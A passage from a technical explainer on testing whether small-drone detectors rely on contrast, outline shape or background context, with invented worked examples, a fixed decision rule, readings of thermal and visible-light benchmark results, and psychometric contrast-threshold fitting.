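Clutter changes the context as well as the background's brightness pattern. A tester can separate these effects by placing the drone in front of something smooth but unusual, such as a plain wall, at the same contrast as before. A detector that relies on contrast would still find the drone, while one that relies on context would miss it. *ContextShift* (2026) tests general detectors in a similar way, replacing the backgrounds of objects from the COCO benchmark with ones that appear with those objects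 more or less often.

Scrambling the outline most clearly distinguishes a detector that relies on shape from the others, but the result depends on the size of the pieces. When Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, the image classifier ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with a 3×3 grid and 28% with a 6×6 grid. Large pieces can leave whole parts of an object intact, so a prediction has to state the piece size.

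### Why failure at low contrast proves little

Every detector needs some contrast, even one that relies entirely on shape. In the white-noise model, halving the contrast halves the detectability of both the drone and its difference from a bird, and the difference is harder to detect to begin with. As contrast falls, a detector that reports only what it can tell apart from a bird would therefore fail before one that reports anything visible. In noisy images, an early failure at low contrast could even be evidence that a detector relies on shape.

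Field results also don't show whether detectors miss small targets because they lose contrast or because they lose the outline. The largest YOLOv8 drone detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed 37.7% of drones in ordinary thermal frames and 65.3% during thermal crossover, when the drone's temperature was close to that of its background. Crossover weakens both the brightness difference and the outline, so the additional misses could come from either. *UAV-DETR* similarly attributes its detector's misses against façades to weak contrast that obscures the drone's boundaries.

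A detector may also fail at low contrast because its training images did not include low contrast. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) measured how well image classifiers and people recognised objects as contrast fell. Nearly all of the classifiers' training images had full contrast, and the paper concludes that this left them with less than ideal tolerance of contrast changes. It suggests training on images with varied contrast, or normalising contrast before the image reaches the network. If either change fixed a drone detector's failures at low contrast, those failures would have been little evidence of whether it also used shape.

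The size of a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret even when its cause is clear. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that the drop reflects both how much the network relies on a cue and how much useful information the image change removed. They estimated the information loss by checking how well a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements still separated the object classes. They then compared blur, which mainly removes texture, with warping, which mainly disrupts shape, at settings where the estimated information loss was similar. All five convolutional image classifiers lost more accuracy from blur, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape. Burgert and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion without matching the information loss, but part of the disagreement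 may arise because they shuffled image patches instead of warping the image.

If a drone detector's misses triple when contrast falls by three-quarters and double when the outline is scrambled, the two effects can't be compared directly. Interactions, in which the effect of one condition depends on another, are more useful evidence. For example, a detector might miss faint drones whose arms people can still make out, but keep finding high-contrast drones with scrambled arms. A general need for visibility would not explain that pattern, or false alarms on shapeless blobs.

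### Two invented detectors

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the probability that a detector finds a drone is

detection probability = logistic(a + b·ln(contrast) + c·(share of outline intact))

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and contrast is taken without its sign. A larger b means that contrast matters more, and a larger c means that the outline does. Detector A has a = 4, b = 2.5 and c = 0.5. Detector B has a = −2, b = 0.8 and c = 5.

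At a contrast of 0.4 with the outline intact, A's sum is 4 + 2.5 × (−0.916) + 0.5 = 2.21, which gives a probability of 90%. The same calculation gives the probabilities for the other conditions.

| Contrast | Outline | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Intact | 90% | 91% |
| 0.1 | Intact | 22% | 76% |
| 0.4 | Scrambled | 85% | 6% |
| 0.1 | Scrambled | 15% | 2% |

A test set of clear-sky images, with every drone intact and at a contrast near 0.4, could not distinguish these detectors by the cues they rely on. More such images would measure the half-point gap between the detectors more precisely but would not reveal its cause. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that any test data resembling the training data have this limit. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) recommends stress tests, which use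 specially designed inputs that can refute an explicit statement of how a model should behave. The bottom three rows of the table are stress tests.

Low contrast separates A from B here only because we know that both find 90% of the drones at high contrast. If someone lowered A's confidence threshold, raising a from 4 to 6 in this model, A would find 68% of intact drones at a contrast of 0.1, not far below B's 76%. It would still rely on contrast as much as before, since b and c would not have changed.

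The two cues can also be compared in the model by expressing the effect of scrambling the outline as an equivalent drop in contrast. Scrambling reduces A's detections as much as lowering the contrast from 0.4 to 0.33 would. For B, the equivalent drop would be from 0.4 to less than 0.001, far below what a tester would call visible. The figure for B is an extrapolation and should not be taken literally, but the drop for A is small and its effect would be easy to measure.

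Percentage-point losses can suggest interactions that are not there. Scrambling always subtracts 0.5 from A's sum, but it lowers A's detection rate by 5 points at a contrast of 0.4, 12 points at 0.165 (where A finds half the intact drones) and 7 points at 0.1. A tester might wrongly conclude that A relies more on shape at intermediate contrast. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain this problem for psychology experiments in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. A change of scale can remove an interaction unless the lines on the graph cross. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan list yes-or-no outcomes and results near the floor or ceiling among the cases where the problem arises. Detection rates can have both features.

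B finds more of the faint, intact drones (76% against 22%), but A finds more of the scrambled, high-contrast ones (85% against 6%). Any rescaling that preserves the order of the results would also preserve this reversal. A tester with only one detector can make the same kind of comparison by running the simple contrast program on the same images.

### A decision rule fixed in advance

A rule for interpreting the results is useful only if the tester can't adjust it to fit them. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a short template for recording such choices before an analysis, partly because decisions that depend on the data can bias performance estimates. For the drone detector, the record would include the image changes, the overlap requirement, the confidence threshold and the cutoffs between verdicts.

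The rule below is one possibility. The tester sets the confidence threshold so that the detector finds about 90% of intact, high-contrast drones, then keeps it fixed. Low contrast means a level at which people still tell the drones from birds nine times out of ten. The blobs match the drones in size, contrast and position. Losses are measured in percentage points below the 90% starting level, and the limits of 20 and 40 are a matter of judgement.

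| Verdict | Loss at low contrast | Loss from scrambling | Loss from both together | Blobs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on contrast | At least 40 | At most 20 | Any | At least 50% |
| Relies on shape | At most 20 | At least 40 | Any | At most 20% |
| Uses both, and needs both | At least 40 | At least 40 | Any | At most 20% |
| Uses both, and can manage with one | At most 20 | At most 20 | At least 40 | At least 50% |
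| Undetermined | Any other combination | | | |

If we treat a blob as a target with none of its outline intact, the rule classifies both detectors correctly, since A reports 85% of blobs and B reports 6%. The rule uses absolute losses because ratios can hide how much a cue matters. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that correctly identifies about 8% of shapes and 2% of textures. It gets the same score on the usual ratio as one that correctly identifies about 80% and 20%. The rule leaves out polarity and blur because their results fit too many explanations.

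A detector that relies on local edges can be misclassified as relying on contrast if the scrambling preserves those edges and the blobs have sharp boundaries. Adding blobs with soft boundaries helps distinguish the two, since a detector that relies on contrast would report those too. The classification also applies only to the target size tested. A detector trained on distant drones without visible arms can be expected to report blobs at that size, but may still use shape on larger drones.

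The main danger in concluding that a detector "relies on shape" is that scrambling does more than rearrange the outline. Jiang and colleagues note that shuffling patches creates breaks at their borders and can mix the object with its background. A detector might fail on these images because they look unlike its training data, or because the scrambling cut through one local feature it depends on, such as a rotor tip. Running the simple contrast program on the scrambled drones shows whether their contrast stayed the same, but it does not rule out either explanation.

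A detector that fails whenever an image is edited could be labelled "uses both, and needs both". To check for this, the tester can include an edit that should make no difference, such as cutting out the drone and pasting it back a few pixels to one side. If the score also drops 40 points after that edit, the other losses aren't evidence of reliance on particular cues. The verdict "can manage with one" could be wrong too, because two modest losses can add up to a large one even if neither cue would be enough alone.

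"Undetermined" is the safest verdict, but the rule will sometimes give it to a detector with a clear preference. Suppose the tester uses different drones in each condition and requires the whole 95% confidence interval of each loss to fall within the limit. With 200 drones per condition, B's loss of 15 points at low contrast would have an interval of about 7 to 22, so the tester could not call B shape-reliant. With 400 drones per condition, the interval would narrow to about 9 to 20 and just fit. Consecutive video frames of one drone don't count as separate drones here. A context detector would also be rated undetermined, however many drones the tester used, because neither low contrast nor scrambling affects it. The tester would then move the drone to unfamiliar surroundings.

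## Reading field results by contrast, background and target size

Often the only evidence about a detector is a set of test videos, their hand-drawn boxes and the detector's output. These videos don't vary one cue while holding another fixed, so they can't establish which cue the detector uses. They can still rule out some explanations for its misses if someone measures the targets first.

### Measuring targets and counting misses

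The tester starts by listing every labelled target and recording its width at the network's input, its signed brightness difference from the surroundings, the standard deviation of the surroundings as a measure of clutter, the video it came from, and whether the detector found it. An IoU threshold of 0.25 keeps small position errors from counting as misses.

A box around a drone also contains the background between its arms, which affects any measurement made inside the box. Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild*, measured contrast as the standard deviation of the grey values within each bird's box. By this measure, a bird among speckled leaves can have high contrast even if its average brightness matches that of the leaves. Comparing the centre of the target with a ring outside the box better measures the difference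 between target and background.

Their results also show the weakness of looking at one property at a time. RT-DETR, a general detector they had fine-tuned on bluebirds, found 77.7% of the birds in the darkest group, 20.6 percentage points less than in its best brightness group. It found 85.7% in the lowest-contrast group, 9.3 points less than in its best contrast group. But the dark birds may also have been the low-contrast ones. All 529 birds came from four recording sessions, so a group could largely reflect one session. The birds were small relative to the 4K frames, but none was small by COCO's definition.

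Size and contrast are often linked too. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) found that small pedestrians were often blurred or low in contrast. It compared each property with the detector's confidence and concluded that small size was the main problem.

A table that breaks results down by two properties at once can show their separate effects. In this invented example, a detector was tested on 500 drones against sky and 500 in front of trees.

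| Drone width | Missed against sky | Missed in front of trees |
|---|---|---|
| 6–10 pixels | 40% of 100 | 55% of 400 |
| 11–16 pixels | 10% of 400 | 25% of 100 |
| All | 16% of 500 | 49% of 500 |

The overall gap between backgrounds is 33 points, but within each size group it is only 15. The other 18 points arise because most drones in front of trees are small.

With more properties, the cells of such a table soon hold too few drones, and a logistic regression can take its place:

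log-odds of a miss = b0 + b1·D + b2·W + b3·C + b4·D·C + b5·D·W

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a miss. D, W and C are the natural logarithms of the absolute brightness difference, the width and the clutter, after each is divided by its median. The last two terms are the interactions of the brightness difference with clutter and with width. If b1 is −2, halving the brightness difference of a drone of median width in median clutter multiplies the odds of a miss by 4, which raises a miss rate of 10% to 31%. If b4 is also −0.5, the factor grows to 5.1 where clutter is twice its median.

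A steep b1 does not show that the detector relies on contrast. In the white-noise model, changing the brightness difference, width or noise scales the detectability of a drone and of its difference from a bird by the same factor, provided both keep their form. A detector that reports anything visible and one that reports only what it can distinguish from a bird would therefore have the same coefficients except b0. Because b0 also depends on the confidence threshold, the regression could not distinguish the two detectors.

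Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so treating them as independent makes the results look far more certain than they are. If each video has m frames and misses within a video have correlation r, then n frames carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)·r) independent ones. The main test set in the next part has 70,214 frames from 60 videos, or about 1,170 per video. If r were 0.5, that would be equivalent to only about 120 independent frames. The tester can allow for this by drawing 60 videos at random with replacement, refitting the regression, and repeating both steps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the estimates for each coefficient gives its 95% confidence interval. With only a handful of videos, this interval is usually still too narrow.

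Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, compared a general detector for ordinary video with detectors for event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness. They tested the detectors on 53,091 cars, people and other road users from 24 videos. They used regression to relate whether a detector found each object to the object's size, its speed and the brightness of the frame, and resampled whole videos to get intervals for average precision (AP). Speed affected the event detectors more than brightness, which had little effect. However, the dark and bright frames came from different scenes, so Feng and Zhou also darkened six of the brighter videos artificially. The performance of the ordinary-video detector collapsed once the simulated camera could no longer amplify the signal enough, while that of the event detectors declined gradually.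 This experiment supports the regression because it changed the brightness while keeping the scenes the same.

If annotators cannot see a drone, they draw no box, so an audit will not count the detector's failure to find it. In Feng and Zhou's dataset, annotators labelled poorly lit scenes using images reconstructed from event camera data, so the labels did not depend on what the ordinary camera could see.

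### The thermal drone benchmark

The most detailed field evidence on small thermal targets comes from the November 2026 benchmark by Lenhard and colleagues. They used three datasets of long-wave infrared video, in which brightness mainly reflects the heat that objects emit:

- CST Anti-UAV has about 238,000 frames in 220 videos, filmed from rotating platforms and from other drones.
- Hamburg2 has 66,438 frames from two cameras, with a harbour for training and a university campus for testing.
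- LRDDv3 has 29,630 frames filmed from another drone, with targets up to 200 metres away. It shows heat in false colours instead of shades of grey.

They trained four sizes of YOLOv8 and three of YOLO11 on CST from random starting weights. Each network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) with 640×640 inputs. The results below are for YOLOv8l, the largest of the four YOLOv8 networks, on the CST test videos, with miss rates and false discovery rates measured at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

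| Background | Test frames | mAP at IoU 0.25 | Miss rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 4,803 | 0.999 | 0.119 | 0.013 |
| Sky | 6,611 | 0.986 | 0.222 | 0.033 |
| Jungle | 13,651 | 0.779 | 0.582 | 0.009 |
| Mountain | 10,687 | 0.768 | 0.511 | 0.020 |
| Urban | 26,004 | 0.617 | 0.678 | 0.024 |
| Building | 8,458 | 0.573 | 0.643 | 0.111 |

A lack of training examples does not explain the poor results against buildings, because building scenes made up 43% of the training frames, while water and sky together made up less than 16%. The number of videos behind each row is a bigger concern, since the water result would rest on about four videos of average length. Lenhard and colleagues also observed that CST contains repeated frames, which occur when a slow thermal camera's output is stored at a normal video rate. If the camera delivered 9 images a second and the file held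 25, 16 of every 25 frames would be copies.

The jungle images contained enough information to detect at least some of the drones that YOLOv8l missed. YOLO11s, a smaller network with the same training data, missed 32.5% of the drones there, compared with 58.2% for YOLOv8l. YOLO11s therefore found drones that YOLOv8l missed, and these made up at least a quarter of all the jungle drones. YOLO11s also made few false detections (false discovery rate 0.021). In urban scenes, by contrast, all seven networks missed more than half of the drones.

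YOLOv8l's miss rate fell as drones got larger, then rose again for the largest. It missed 70.5% of drones with a box area under 64 pixels (8×8), 45.2% of those from 64 to 256 pixels, 34.3% of those from 256 to 1,024, and 69.0% of those larger still, up to 96×96 pixels. Lenhard and colleagues suggest that the network missed the smallest drones because they are smaller than one cell of its finest feature map, and the largest because they make up no more than 1% of the annotations. The largest drones' arms should be the easiest to see, so the high miss rate could mean that the network had learned to look for small patches, or that it had learned the drone's shape only at small sizes.

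*CST Anti-UAV* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that every frame was manually labelled for thermal crossover and other conditions. YOLOv8l's miss rate was 0.377 without crossover, 0.653 with it and 0.537 overall, which implies that about 58% of the test drones were in crossover. If those drones had been as easy to find as the others, the overall miss rate would have been 0.377, so crossover could account for at most 30% of the misses. For the other six networks, the miss rate was 33 to 39 percentage points higher with crossover than without it.

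Two other labels were also associated with more misses. The miss rate was 0.718 in scenes with several moving objects besides the drone, compared with 0.494 in other scenes. The difference was smaller for changes in the drone's immediate surroundings, with a miss rate of 0.604 when they changed and 0.532 when they did not.

The background and crossover results partly describe the same drones. When Lenhard and colleagues plotted the drones in building scenes, those that all seven networks missed were mostly along the façade, where crossover labels were also common. Some of the missed drones there had no crossover label, which could mean that the building's structure mattered or that a yes-or-no label left out some low-contrast drones. Annotators may also be more likely to mark crossover when a drone is hard to see, in which case the label partly reflects the difficulty it is meant to explain.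 Lenhard and colleagues conclude that the effects of these conditions "cannot be fully disentangled" from the characteristics of the target and its environment.

YOLOv8s, which reported drones more freely than the other networks, had a false discovery rate of 0.590 in jungle and 0.596 in building scenes, but only 0.056 against sky and 0.017 over water. A detector that reports compact patches or local edges would be expected to produce this pattern, but one that matches a drone's shape only loosely could produce it too. YOLOv8l's rate in jungle was 0.009, so training on these videos does not inevitably produce a detector that routinely reports leaves as drones.

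Part of the high rate in building scenes came from aircraft that the networks classified as drones. In one frame, YOLOv8l marked an aircraft as a drone and missed the actual drone. Counting such errors by target size would help show whether the detector failed to use the available shape information or the images contained too little of it.

On-screen characters set off false detections, and where one covered a drone, both the annotator's box and the detector's box shifted onto the character. The evaluation can therefore count detected text as a correct drone detection. An audit should exclude targets that overlap with text, or at least count them separately.

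### Changing the camera or the training data

Lenhard and colleagues also tested each YOLOv8l network on datasets it had not trained on. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.25.

| Training data | Tested on CST | Tested on Hamburg2 | Tested on LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2 | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.002 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.418 |

The choice of training data affected mAP on CST much more than the choice of network did. YOLOv8l scored between 0.131 and 0.747 when trained on different datasets or on a single Hamburg2 camera, while the seven networks trained on CST scored between 0.648 and 0.759.

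Networks trained on grey images failed almost completely on the false-colour images of LRDDv3, while the network trained on LRDDv3 did well on Hamburg2. False colour can change which parts of an image look bright but leaves the drone's outline in place, so the failure might suggest that the networks rely on brightness patterns. But LRDDv3 also has different viewpoints and scenery, and Lenhard and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of colour. Running the same network on the grey test images and on false-colour versions of them would isolate that effect.

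The two Hamburg2 cameras come closer to a matched comparison because they filmed the same flights. On the FLIR camera's footage, a network trained on InfraTec footage scored 0.614, nearly as high as the 0.625 of a network trained on FLIR footage. On the InfraTec camera's footage, the FLIR-trained network scored 0.459, compared with 0.690 for the InfraTec-trained network. Differences in drones or sites can't explain this loss, because both were the same. But the cameras differed in resolution, optics, field of view and image processing, so target size and contrast are both possible causes.

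Automatic gain control is one kind of processing that can change a target's contrast when the target itself hasn't changed. Suppose a camera spreads the temperatures in view evenly over 256 grey levels, and a drone is 2 °C warmer than the sky. If the scene spans 20 °C, the drone is about 26 levels brighter than the sky. If a hot chimney comes into view and widens the span to 80 °C, the difference shrinks to about 6 levels, although the drone's temperature and size are the same. Many cameras use more complicated mappings, and datasets rarely document them, so a tester usually can't recover the original temperatures.

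In footage from the FLIR camera, YOLOv8l lost a drone that was still visible after an abrupt contrast shift, probably caused by gain control. A tester could find more such cases by looking for every frame where the brightness distribution of the whole image jumps, then comparing detections in the ten frames before and after. If the detector often lost drones when the shift weakened their contrast and found them again when the shift strengthened it, the likely cause would be contrast, or the outline that weakens with it.

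### Cluttered backgrounds in visible light

In visible-light video, drones can be close in colour to the buildings and trees behind them, and branches can resemble their arms. Whether these backgrounds make detection harder depends on the detector and the score. Munir, Siddiqui and Anwar (2024), in *Investigation of UAV Detection in Images with Complex Backgrounds and Rainy Artifacts*, trained four general detectors separately on drone images with only sky in the background and on images with varied backgrounds. YOLOv5m had an mAP@50 of 87.7% on the sky images and 95.6% on the varied ones, while Faster R-CNN fell from 86.5% to 78.0%. Under the stricter mAP@50:95, all four detectors did worse on the varied images. Because the training data differed, and the varied set had almost three times as many training images, the comparison does not isolate the effect of background.

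Munir and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by adding artificial rain to the same test images. YOLOv5m's mAP@50 fell from 95.6% to 66.8% in drizzle and 47.2% in torrential rain. The drones, their sizes and the scenes stayed the same, but the rain both lowered contrast and added streaks, which create edges and break up outlines.

A series of papers on YOLO-FEDER FusionNet shows how much the effect of a background can depend on training. The network combines a YOLO detector with FEDER, a segmentation network for camouflaged objects such as animals. The researchers tested it on two sets of real images of a single drone model, R1 with mostly buildings in the background and R2 with mostly trees. The first row of the table comes from *YOLO-FEDER FusionNet* (2024), and the others come from *Performance optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for robust drone detection* (Lenhard, Weinmann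 and Koch, 2026).

| Detector | Training images | Missed in R1 (buildings) | Missed in R2 (trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5l | Simple synthetic | 46.3% | 74.5% |
| YOLOv5l | Realistic synthetic and real | 24.1% | 34.5% |
| YOLOv9c | Realistic synthetic and real | 23.9% | 40.6% |
| YOLOv8l | Realistic synthetic and real | 21.5% | 16.6% |
| YOLO-FEDER with YOLOv8l | Realistic synthetic and real | 18.8% | 8.5% |

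With the simple training images, YOLOv5l's miss rate was 28 percentage points higher for drones in front of trees than for drones in front of buildings. Better training data cut this gap to about 10 points, and YOLOv8l missed fewer drones in front of trees. The gap therefore depends on the training data and the model, and doesn't measure how hard trees are in general.

R1 and R2 are also poorly matched because the researchers recorded R1 with an 8 mm lens and R2 with a 25 mm lens. On the same camera and at the same distance, a drone would appear about three times as wide in R2. This extra size could partly hide how much trees make detection harder.

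The gain from the camouflage network is similarly uncertain, because the network ran on square crops that the researchers placed around the drone's known position, while the plain YOLO detectors in the table ran on whole images. In another comparison in the 2026 paper, cropping alone raised the share of R2 drones that YOLOv5l missed from 37.6% to 64.7%.

Annotation can create an apparent background effect. The 2024 paper found that people had drawn the boxes in R1 and R2 somewhat too large. To match them, the researchers enlarged the detector's boxes by amounts that depended on box size, without retraining the network. On 1080×1080 crops, this raised mAP@50 from 0.636 to 0.681 in R1 and from 0.423 to 0.701 in R2. The much lower original score in front of trees was largely due to a difference in how tightly people had drawn the boxes.

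Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch also found that 75–80% of the 2026 network's false detections in one camera view were on windows. In another view, buildings and vegetation accounted for about 90% of the falsely marked pixels. False detections from a version with a YOLOv8m backbone averaged 21×11 pixels, about half the width and height of the drones it found. This fits a detector that responds to small local patterns. But a plain YOLOv8m had practically no false detections in R1, so the false detections may come from the added camouflage network or the cropping. The missed drones overlapped in size with the ones the network found, so small size alone does not explain the misses.

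*UAV-DETR* shows examples of its detector missing drones against façades and confusing birds with drones, but doesn't count these errors. In another image, branches broke up the outline of a drone, and all five YOLO-type detectors missed it while UAV-DETR found it with a confidence of 0.80. UAV-DETR may be able to recognise a drone from fragments of its outline, but a nearly identical image could also have been in its training set. The researchers kept one frame from every five in their videos and randomly assigned 70% of the kept frames to training. For a test frame from the middle of a video, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of the two nearest kept frames was in the training set. Splitting the data by video avoids this problem.

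### Matching targets on size and background

In matching, the tester compares targets that differ in only one measurable property. In the invented example above, comparing only drones of the same width reduced the gap between trees and sky from 33 points to 15. A tester could do the same with the CST labels by selecting drones 8 to 16 pixels wide without thermal crossover and comparing building scenes with sky scenes. If the gap disappeared, size and crossover would be enough to explain it. If it remained, the tester could also match the drones on brightness difference.

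Matching brightness difference and clutter separately is better than matching the signal-to-clutter ratio. A drone that differs by 30 grey levels from a background with a standard deviation of 10 has the same ratio as one that differs by 6 levels from a background with a standard deviation of 2, but the first has much stronger background edges around it.

Some drones will have no match. If every drone in front of trees differs from its background by less than 15 levels, and every drone in the sky by more than 25, no drone in front of trees has the same brightness difference as one in the sky. A regression will still estimate the effect of trees at equal contrast, but only by assuming that its curve holds where there are no data. Reporting how many drones were matched reveals this problem.

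The closest matches often come from a single flight. When the 12-pixel drone descends from the sky to the trees, its size stays the same, but its contrast and polarity both change. A better comparison uses frames where the drone passes sunlit leaves with the same average brightness as the sky. The brightness difference is then −30 against both backgrounds, while the standard deviation of the background rises from 3 to perhaps 20.

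If the detector now misses the drone, neither the drone's size nor a smaller average brightness difference can be the reason. The leaves may have broken up the drone's outline, their edges may have competed with that outline, or the detector may expect drones to have sky around them. If the detector finds the same drone in front of an equally bright plain wall, the clutter is the likely cause. But leaves that break up an outline also add competing edges, so even well-matched field data cannot separate these two effects.

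## Measuring detection while varying contrast and polarity

Building test images gives a tester more control than selecting frames from recorded footage. The tester can place the same drone in the same spot at any brightness, so that only its contrast differs between images.

### Inserting a drone at a chosen contrast

The tester starts with a template of the drone, a grid of numbers m that are 1 where the drone fills a pixel, 0 where it is absent, and in between along its boundary. If B is the mean brightness of the surroundings and c is the signed Weber contrast, each pixel of the new image is

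new brightness = (1 − m) × old brightness + m × (1 + c) × B

In a sky with a brightness of 120, a contrast of −0.25 gives the drone a brightness of 90. The tester can keep the drone's boundary from looking too sharp by blurring the template the way the lens would blur a real drone. The formula removes the sensor noise inside the drone, so the tester has to add back noise of the same strength.

Zero contrast, where the drone's average brightness matches the background's, is worth including. The drone disappears against a clear sky, but against trees it remains as a smooth patch among varied leaves, so a detector may still find it.

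Small shifts in position can matter for small targets. On a feature map with stride 8, a 12-pixel drone may be centered on one cell or straddle the border between two, so the tester should shift it by a random 0 to 7 pixels in each direction. To vary size, the tester can render the drone separately at widths such as 6, 12 and 24 pixels, because enlarging a small picture would also enlarge its blur. The tester should then plot a separate detection curve for each size.

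Changing c still weakens the drone's edges along with its contrast. But unlike a field audit, the method rules out size and scenery as causes of the misses.

### Fitting a psychometric curve

A psychometric curve gives the probability of detection at each contrast. *Learning to Observe* (2019) sets out the general form, which combines an S-shaped function with a guess rate. With a logistic function of the logarithm of contrast, it becomes

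detection probability = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + (α/c)^β)

where c is now the contrast without its sign. The guess rate γ is the probability that the detector reports a box at the right place when no drone is there, which the tester can measure on copies of the images without the drone. If γ is 0, the threshold α is the contrast at which the detector finds half the drones. The slope β describes how quickly detection improves, since doubling the contrast multiplies the odds of detection by 2^β.

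Suppose a tester inserts a dark 12-pixel drone at 100 positions in the sky, with five contrasts tested at each position, and the detector detects nothing at those positions when the drone is absent. The counts are invented.

| Contrast | Drones found, out of 100 | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 18.2 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 51.6 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 83.7 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 96.1 |

These counts are most probable when the threshold α is 0.097 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.109) and the slope β is 2.27 (1.9 to 2.6). Each doubling of contrast multiplies the odds of detection by 4.8, and the fitted probability of detection rises from 25% at a contrast of 0.060 to 75% at 0.158.

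Deviance measures how far the counts lie from the fitted curve. Here it is 3.8. If the curve is right, deviance should average about 3, which is the five contrasts minus the two fitted numbers. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used the same check on 19 people who judged images at five mixing levels between a duck and a rabbit. The mean deviance ranged from 1.98 to 3.19 across the conditions.

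A tester would normally use the same 100 positions at every contrast, and a patch of cloud that hides the drone at one contrast tends to hide it at others. The 500 trials are therefore usually not independent, although the confidence intervals above assume they are. Resampling whole positions, or whole videos if many positions come from one, gives a more accurate interval, as in the field audit. Running the same image twice adds no information because a detector, unlike a person, normally gives the same output both times.

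A shallow slope can be an artefact of averaging. If the threshold is 0.05 in clear sky and 0.2 in broken cloud, one curve fitted to both will be shallower than the curve for either. The fit can also be wrong at high contrast. If a detector misses 10% of drones however high the contrast, perhaps because they lie near the edge of the frame, its detection rate will never exceed 90%, and the formula needs another parameter for this maximum.

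The contrast threshold also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) separates an observer's sensitivity from the criterion for answering "yes", and a detector's confidence threshold acts as such a criterion. For example, a detector might find 55% of drones at some contrast and report a box at 1% of matching empty positions. Lowering the confidence threshold might raise these figures to 79% and 5%. In the standard model of detection, where responses to targets and to empty positions follow two bell curves of equal width, both pairs of figures imply that the curves' centres are 2.45 standard deviations apart. The detector therefore reports more drones at the lower threshold but is no better at distinguishing them from empty sky. Contrast thresholds are comparable only between detectors with the same false-alarm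 rate.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured contrast thresholds for models that answer questions about images. They showed the models patterns of filtered noise at up to 160 contrasts and asked, in 25 different wordings, whether a pattern was visible. The models' sensitivity varied with the fineness of the pattern somewhat as human sensitivity does, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.86, but no model matched people in absolute sensitivity. The results also depended strongly on the wording. The fitted curve had no guess rate, so a wording that encouraged a model to answer "yes" to a blank image would have made its threshold look lower. Setting a detector's confidence threshold low can have the same effect.

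### Comparing the threshold with the limit of the image

A high contrast threshold may mean that the detector is poor or that the image contains too little information. The optimal-detectability formula for white noise helps distinguish the two. Suppose the drone covers 64 pixels, and both the detector and the optimal rule produce about one false alarm per frame. The optimal rule then needs a detectability of 4.5 to find half the drones. It reaches that level at a contrast of 0.014 against a sky with a brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 3, but needs a contrast of 0.14 against trees with a brightness of 80 and a standard deviation of 20.

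If the detector's contrast threshold is 0.097 against the sky and 0.20 against the trees, it doubles mostly because the target is harder for any detector to find against the trees. The detector needs 6.9 times the optimal contrast against the sky but only 1.4 times against the trees, so it uses far less of the available information in the easier scene. The figure for trees is only a rough guide because leaves are not white noise.

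Human observers provide a comparison that does not depend on a model of the background. If their threshold is lower than the detector's, the detector is not using all the available information. They should see the same pixels as the detector, magnified if necessary, with no extra frames. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) describes the usual experiment, in which a person sees two displays, one with the pattern and one without, and says which contained it. A tester can give a detector the same test by running it on both images and counting it as correct when its highest confidence is in the image with the drone, so no confidence threshold is needed. Guessing is right half the time, so γ is 0.5 and the threshold α corresponds to 75% correct.

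The same paper replaces the human participant with an image-quality formula and compares the formula's thresholds with those from a published model of human contrast sensitivity. Such a model could let a tester avoid recruiting people for tests with drones against a clear sky. But the paper's basic contrast test uses a uniform background, so a match on that test would be weak evidence of a match for drones against trees.

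### Contrast failures that training can remove

Lowering the contrast of the whole image, rather than of the target alone, weakens the clutter along with the drone, so the signal-to-clutter ratio stays the same apart from rounding. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, ran this test on image classifiers by moving every pixel towards mid-grey. They then retrained five of the networks for five passes through the training data, giving each image a random contrast between 1% and 100%. The table gives the accuracy of two of these five networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

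| Contrast | ResNet50, original | ResNet50, retrained | InceptionV3, original | InceptionV3, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% | 74% | 77% | 77% |
| 15% | 40% | 74% | 74% | 77% |
| 5% | 7% | 71% | 49% | 75% |
| 1% | 0% | 52% | 0% | 60% |

The weights of the original and retrained networks correlated at over 99.9%. Such a small change is unlikely to have replaced one way of recognising objects with another, so ResNet50's sharp drop in performance at 5% contrast probably does not show that it lacked shape information. However, these networks classified large objects, and training with varied contrast would not help a drone detector when the target's signal is below the noise.

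### Reversing polarity

The polarity test reverses the sign of the contrast between the object and its background without changing the size of the contrast. For example, if the sky has a brightness of 120, a drone's brightness is changed from 90 to 150, while its outline stays the same. This reversal happens naturally in thermal video when a warm drone passes from a cold sky to sunlit ground that is hotter than the drone.

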